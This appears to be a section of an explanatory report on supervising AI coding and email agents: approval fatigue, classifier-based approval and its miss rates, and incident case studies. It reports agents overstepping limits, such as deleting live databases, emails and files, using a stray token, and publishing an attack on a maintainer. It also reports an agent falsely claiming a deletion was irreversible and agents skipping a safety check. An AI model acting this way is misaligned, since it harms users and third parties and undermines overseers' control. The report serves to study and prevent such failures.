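Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

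On the most complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while requests for approval made up 11%. This suggests that the model responds to its own uncertainty to some extent, which is encouraging because Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

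Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from companies that use its models in their own products. Of these, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude made these classifications from the system prompt and the conversation around each call. Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they checked the method on internal data where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. People may also review the results later, outside the data Anthropic receives.

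The share with a person involved fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so the work that is hardest to get right may receive the least supervision.

The 0.8% figure is easy to misread, because it counts calls and not tasks. If a task takes 100 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call is:

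1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

The calls probably aren't independent, since irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work, such as customer service, so the true share of tasks is unknown. The study also doesn't report how often a person was involved in the irreversible calls, which matters more for safety than the overall 73%.

All of this evidence comes from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and the findings about experience come from one coding product. Programmers can test an agent's work before releasing it, but in law or medicine, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it, so people there may supervise agents differently.

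Users also may not save their attention for risky operations. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), a study of 73 people using a website editor, participants in one group could do each task themselves or hand it to an AI assistant. Their choice was not significantly related to the kind of operation, such as creating or deleting content. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in delegation.

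### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to approval prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts. A later count put the figure at 97%.

A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless, because most of the requests may be safe to accept. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requested actions are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 30 and accept the other 97%. A person who refused 30 requests at random would have the same acceptance rate, but would stop only about one of the harmful actions. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which actions were harmful.

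Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

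This is much stronger evidence of fatigue than the acceptance rate. It may exaggerate the problem, though, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. Some may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test could do real damage.

In the earlier deletion example, the agent is 90% sure that the owner wants a file gone. If the owner had the testers' miss rate of 86.4%, the expected utility of asking would fall to −10.1, compared with −11 for deleting without asking, so the prompt would give almost no protection.

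People seem to scrutinize other kinds of request more. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may be reading plans more carefully, but part of the gap between 39% and 3% exists because rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to revise it.

Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Counting only the permission prompts that people see therefore overstates how often people approve agents' actions.

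### Passing approvals to a classifier

Anthropic's response was "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, decides on most of the actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's requested actions. A fast check flags anything doubtful, and a slower check reasons about the flagged actions. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

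Anthropic initially reported that, on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. On 52 real overeager actions, it missed 17%. That is only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Determining what the user had authorized was the hardest part for the classifier, as it often is for the agent itself.

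Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action by hand. Its later experiment suggests that few people are that careful. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but would have interrupted everyone.

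Records of real use suggest the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their projects were.

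Willison (2026), in a post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, accepts that a classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an outside test found a much higher miss rate of 81% on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

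The miss rates of 11%, 17% and 81% differ partly because the tests had different purposes. The 11% rate comes from commands that the researchers chose because they were obviously dangerous, and the 81% rate comes from cases meant to be unclear. A user who gives vague instructions should probably expect a miss rate above 11%.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that, with the classifier, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. The code editor Cursor has a similar feature. Its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.

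In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Approving every step or being able to intervene

The main argument for requiring a user's approval at every step is that the user can refuse an action before it does any damage, and an approval settles whether the action is authorized. A classifier can only estimate what the user would permit. This is a good reason to start with close supervision, as Wu and colleagues advise, particularly when an agent is new and nobody knows its typical mistakes.

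Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that the focus should be on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in less friction, but the experiment with the testers supports its criticism of constant approval requests.

There is much less evidence that people intervene well when they aren't approving each step. Anthropic counted interruptions but not the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt, and Chen and colleagues found that people often need help recognizing when to step in. According to a Social Science Research Council primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, people who intervene need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and act before a small problem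 grows. Someone who leaves an agent running for 45 minutes to attend a meeting may understand the system and be able to control it, but can't see a problem in time to act.

The two positions are compatible if approval prompts are rare. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, an agent that asked only before those would prompt the user about once every 125 calls.

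*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that asking for approval too often can reduce safety. Suppose a session has 100 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, and the reviewer refuses 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as the testers did. If the harness prompted for every action, the reviewer would stop 11% of the dangerous ones. If it could instead limit its prompts to 20 actions that included 80% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer would stop 17% of those, or about 14% of the total.

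Both figures are very low, so showing prompts less often is not enough by itself. People would probably pay closer attention to rare prompts than the testers did to their first few, which would help, but this experiment didn't test that. The approach also depends on someone correctly labeling the dangerous actions in advance.

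## Incident reports of agents exceeding their instructions

The testers in Anthropic's experiment saw the dangerous command before it ran, but in the best-known incidents from ordinary use, the agent usually acted without showing anyone the harmful step first. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the people affected, so the accounts are detailed but one-sided.

### Replit and the code freeze

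In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app for browsing a database of business contacts. He was using Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from a user's descriptions. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, the app and the database were both on Replit, and the agent could change the live data as well as the code.

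Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), not to change any of it without permission. The agent deleted the database anyway, which Fortune (2025) reports held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune calls the freeze a protective measure, but software can't have been enforcing it, because the agent's commands still worked.

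Lemkin already knew that the agent didn't reliably obey such instructions, but it kept the same access. In a post quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, he wrote that he had been excited to get back to Replit that day "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes".

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that the deletion couldn't be undone. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also covers database changes. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback against the agent's advice and got the data back.

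Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. This separation would probably have prevented the loss, because a mistaken command would have reached only test data. A read-only credential for the live database would also have worked, because it would have enforced the freeze instead of relying on the agent to obey it.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

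Willison reproduces Yue's posts and a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, the last time in capitals, but it kept running commands. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, which removed her instruction. Wang and colleagues' experiment with nearly the same instruction makes this plausible. But according to CoClaw, a site about OpenClaw, nobody has independently confirmed the cause.

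Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent carried on after 6:01, because Yue had only just sent those messages. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its turn, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. A developer would need to know which happened, because the first is a fault in the harness and the second in the model's behavior.

CoClaw adds that OpenClaw's documentation already described ways to require approval and to interrupt the agent, but that Yue's exact setup is unknown. A simpler limit, permission to read emails but not delete them, would have been enough, because the agent only had to suggest deletions.

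In Yue's case, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. The case shows how relying on small-scale success, as Wu and colleagues suggest, can go wrong. If her explanation is right, the test didn't reveal the problem because the test inbox was smaller than the real one.

### PocketOS and the unrelated credential

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

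The agent found that two credentials didn't match, and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It needed a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete data. The agent sent a single request, and the live database was gone within nine seconds. The agent hadn't asked anyone first, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

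In its later explanation, the agent quoted one of its written rules, which prohibited destructive or irreversible Git commands unless the user requested them. The rule didn't strictly cover deleting a Railway volume, which isn't a Git command, but most people would understand that it applied. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so Crane believed they were gone too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and people arrived to collect cars that its customers had no record of renting out. Crane spent the day helping the customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

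Railway later recovered all the data. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

Several limits could have prevented the damage. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by software took effect at once. A Railway employee had acknowledged this gap to a customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a loss earlier the same month. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to these deletions, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced. This is probably the most useful fix, because it works even if the agent has the wrong token and is mistaken about what it is deleting.

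A narrower token might also have helped. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but conceded that Railway's design didn't make the right choice obvious. These limits restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. A token restricted to staging could not have deleted the live data, but one for managing web addresses in the live environment might still have been able to.

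Crane also wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Typing "DELETE" wouldn't be enough, since an agent can type it too. A message to the owner's phone would at least bring in a person.

### The 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a working project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. The fullest account is Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026). The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror (a second copy) of the project. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the request was one of several jobs on software for analyzing stock-options data, and most of the others went well.

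The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders somewhere else. For example, "mirror\data" might lead to "project\data". Deleting a junction removes only the link, but the agent's script opened junctions and deleted what it found inside, which erased the project's real files.

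The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live. The script also damaged the folder where Git kept the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent reported the mistake in a message that began by telling the developer to stop and read, but the script had already finished.

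This case differs from the others because deleting the old mirror was a reasonable part of refreshing it, but the agent was wrong about what the script would do. An approval prompt might not have helped much, since a developer would probably have approved deleting an old mirror, and few people would notice in the code that the script followed junctions. Once running, the script deleted about 470 live files a second, too fast for anyone to intervene.

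A sandbox that allowed changes only to the mirror would have prevented the loss, if it checked each file's actual location and not just the path the script used. But Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux. A recent backup on another machine would have made the mistake easy to fix.

Neither outlet verified the loss independently, and the original Reddit post has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported. This kind of accident isn't limited to Anthropic's agent. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex describes losing about 240 GB of data, including files outside the project. The user had redirected standard Windows folders to another drive.

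### An agent with a combative persona

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he turned down a code change from an OpenClaw agent with the account name MJ Rathbun. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him for the decision. Shambaugh describes the incident over several posts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

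The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog often about its work so they could follow along without receiving messages. When it reported comments from other people, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had not requested the attack or read it before it appeared. They responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally, and left it running for six more days.

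The operator also published SOUL.md, the agent's persona file, which called the agent a "scientific programming God". The file told it to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. It also included the line "Don't stand down" and advised the agent to try to work things out before asking for help. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, and said everything else was "fair game".

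Shambaugh stresses how mild the file is. It contains no tricks for getting around a model's safety training and no instruction to harm anyone. But it gives the agent a role in which a public attack was a fairly natural response to rejection. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that a persona's content can make a model more or less cautious.

But the persona may not be the cause, and the agent may not have acted alone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved. The best evidence that the agent acted alone is its activity record, in which Shambaugh found that it published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night. The operator could still have sent it a message at any time during that stretch, and outsiders cannot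 check the private instructions.

It is also unclear who wrote the persona. In OpenClaw's default file, the agent reads, "This file is yours to evolve", and the operator didn't know when some of the most combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others. If so, the agent was rewriting some of its standing instructions without anyone reviewing the changes.

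Whether the agent exceeded its instructions is debatable. The operator had told it to blog and to answer people as it liked, so the attack was arguably within the wording of those instructions, even if it was not what the operator wanted. The attack harmed Shambaugh, who had not given permission for any of it.

The agent ran in a sandbox on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's data but not Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish on the web. Holding each post as a draft until the operator approved it would have given the operator a chance to stop the attack, though this operator seemed to want to be asked as little as possible. Deleting the post later would have been a poor substitute, because it could already have swayed readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

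### Anthropic's internal log

Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehavior inside the company. The published examples include an agent that deleted remote Git branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a live database.

Some further examples, adapted from the log, show how ordinary the requests can be:

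- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only those on their own computer.
- A user wrote "cancel my job". The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.
- An agent's login failed partway through a task, so it searched through settings and files for other tokens.
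- A check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

The search for tokens is much like the start of the PocketOS incident. In the last example, the agent treated a safeguard as one more error to fix.

Anthropic distinguishes overeager behavior from honest mistakes about how much an action will affect. The PocketOS incident involved both, if the agent's explanation is accurate. The agent was overeager when it used a token it happened to find, and it was mistaken when it believed that the deletion would affect only staging. Stopping to ask works well against overeagerness but less well against mistakes, because an agent that asks "May I delete this staging volume?" may pass its false belief on to the person.

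### Prompts, access and human decisions

| Incident | Limits in the prompt | Access the task didn't need | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Freeze the code and ask before changing it | Changing live data | Agent didn't ask |
| Yue | Wait for approval | Deleting emails | Came too late |
| PocketOS | No unrequested destructive Git commands | Deleting live data | Agent didn't ask |
| 48,000 files | None known | Changing the live project | Came too late |
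| Shambaugh | Very few | Publishing without review | Operator didn't review the post |

Prompts mattered in most of these incidents, but in different ways. Lemkin's instructions were clear, and the agent broke them. Yue's instruction was also clear, but it had probably disappeared from the text the model was reading. The matplotlib case is the only one of the five where the known prompts clearly encouraged the agent to act without asking, so it is the closest to the risk Wu and colleagues warned about. None of the accounts establishes that a persistence instruction caused the harm.

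The most consistent factor is that the agents had more access than they needed. At Replit, at PocketOS and in Yue's inbox, the agent could have done its assigned work without the permission that made the loss possible, and removing that permission would have prevented the loss whatever the model did. As Crane puts it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." He adds that PocketOS was using what he considered the best model available, so a more capable model doesn't make limits on access unnecessary.

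A timely human decision is missing just as often, but adding one would have been a less dependable remedy. *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) describes an incident from April 2026 in which Gaubert asked Claude Code to remove one outdated Git worktree, a separate working copy of a project. When the agent suggested a cleanup, Gaubert answered in time but approved it without checking it properly. The agent then removed all 29 active worktrees, along with every change Gaubert hadn't yet saved in Git.

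### Rates and causes

Incident reports can't show how often agents do this kind of damage, and comparing incident counts can mislead. Suppose one agent causes a disaster in one of every million sessions and runs 10 million sessions, while another causes one in every 50,000 sessions and runs 100,000. The first would produce about ten incidents and the second about two, although the second is 20 times as dangerous per session.

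Counting entries in incident databases doesn't solve this, because the entries often depend on the same press coverage. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page links five reports to the one Replit incident, including The Register's, so a count of reports would exaggerate the number of incidents. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is AI-generated. News coverage can add errors too. In the matplotlib case, the technology site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

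An agent's apology is weak evidence of what caused its behavior. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025), and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, in response to a question that often assumes it did something wrong. It can reread its commands and the rules in its prompt, so it may describe those correctly, but the reason it gives for breaking a rule may be plausible without being the actual cause.

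People can check some parts of an agent's apology. Crane compared the rules that the agent quoted with his project's rules and Cursor's published prompt, and found them consistent. The agent's claim about guessing can't be checked this way, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot itself. Replit's agent was wrong about whether a rollback was possible, a much easier question than why it had deleted the database.

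An experiment like Wang and colleagues' could test a suspected cause. For the matplotlib case, someone could give many copies of an agent the same rejection, half with the combative lines in the persona file and half without, and compare the number of attacks in each group. Without such a test, it is reasonable to suspect that the persona contributed to the attack, but not to conclude that it did.

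### Disputes over fault

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and blamed the systems around the model more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, criticized Railway's tokens, and also criticized PocketOS for leaving one where the agent could find it. Railway acknowledged that its design had contributed. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when the data was recovered, according to its *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

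After the loss of the 48,000 files, much of the criticism on Reddit focused on the developer for not keeping a remote backup. A backup would have limited the damage, but not having one doesn't excuse a script that deleted the wrong files. When several parties could have prevented the same loss, showing that one was careless doesn't clear the others.

The people giving these accounts also have a stake in how the incidents are told. Crane had angry customers and had contacted lawyers, Railway sells hosting to people who use agents, and Rathbun's operator had good reason to play down their own part. They are most convincing when they admit something against their own interest, as when Railway acknowledged that its software interface lacked the undo window, or when the developer acknowledged that there was no current copy of the project.
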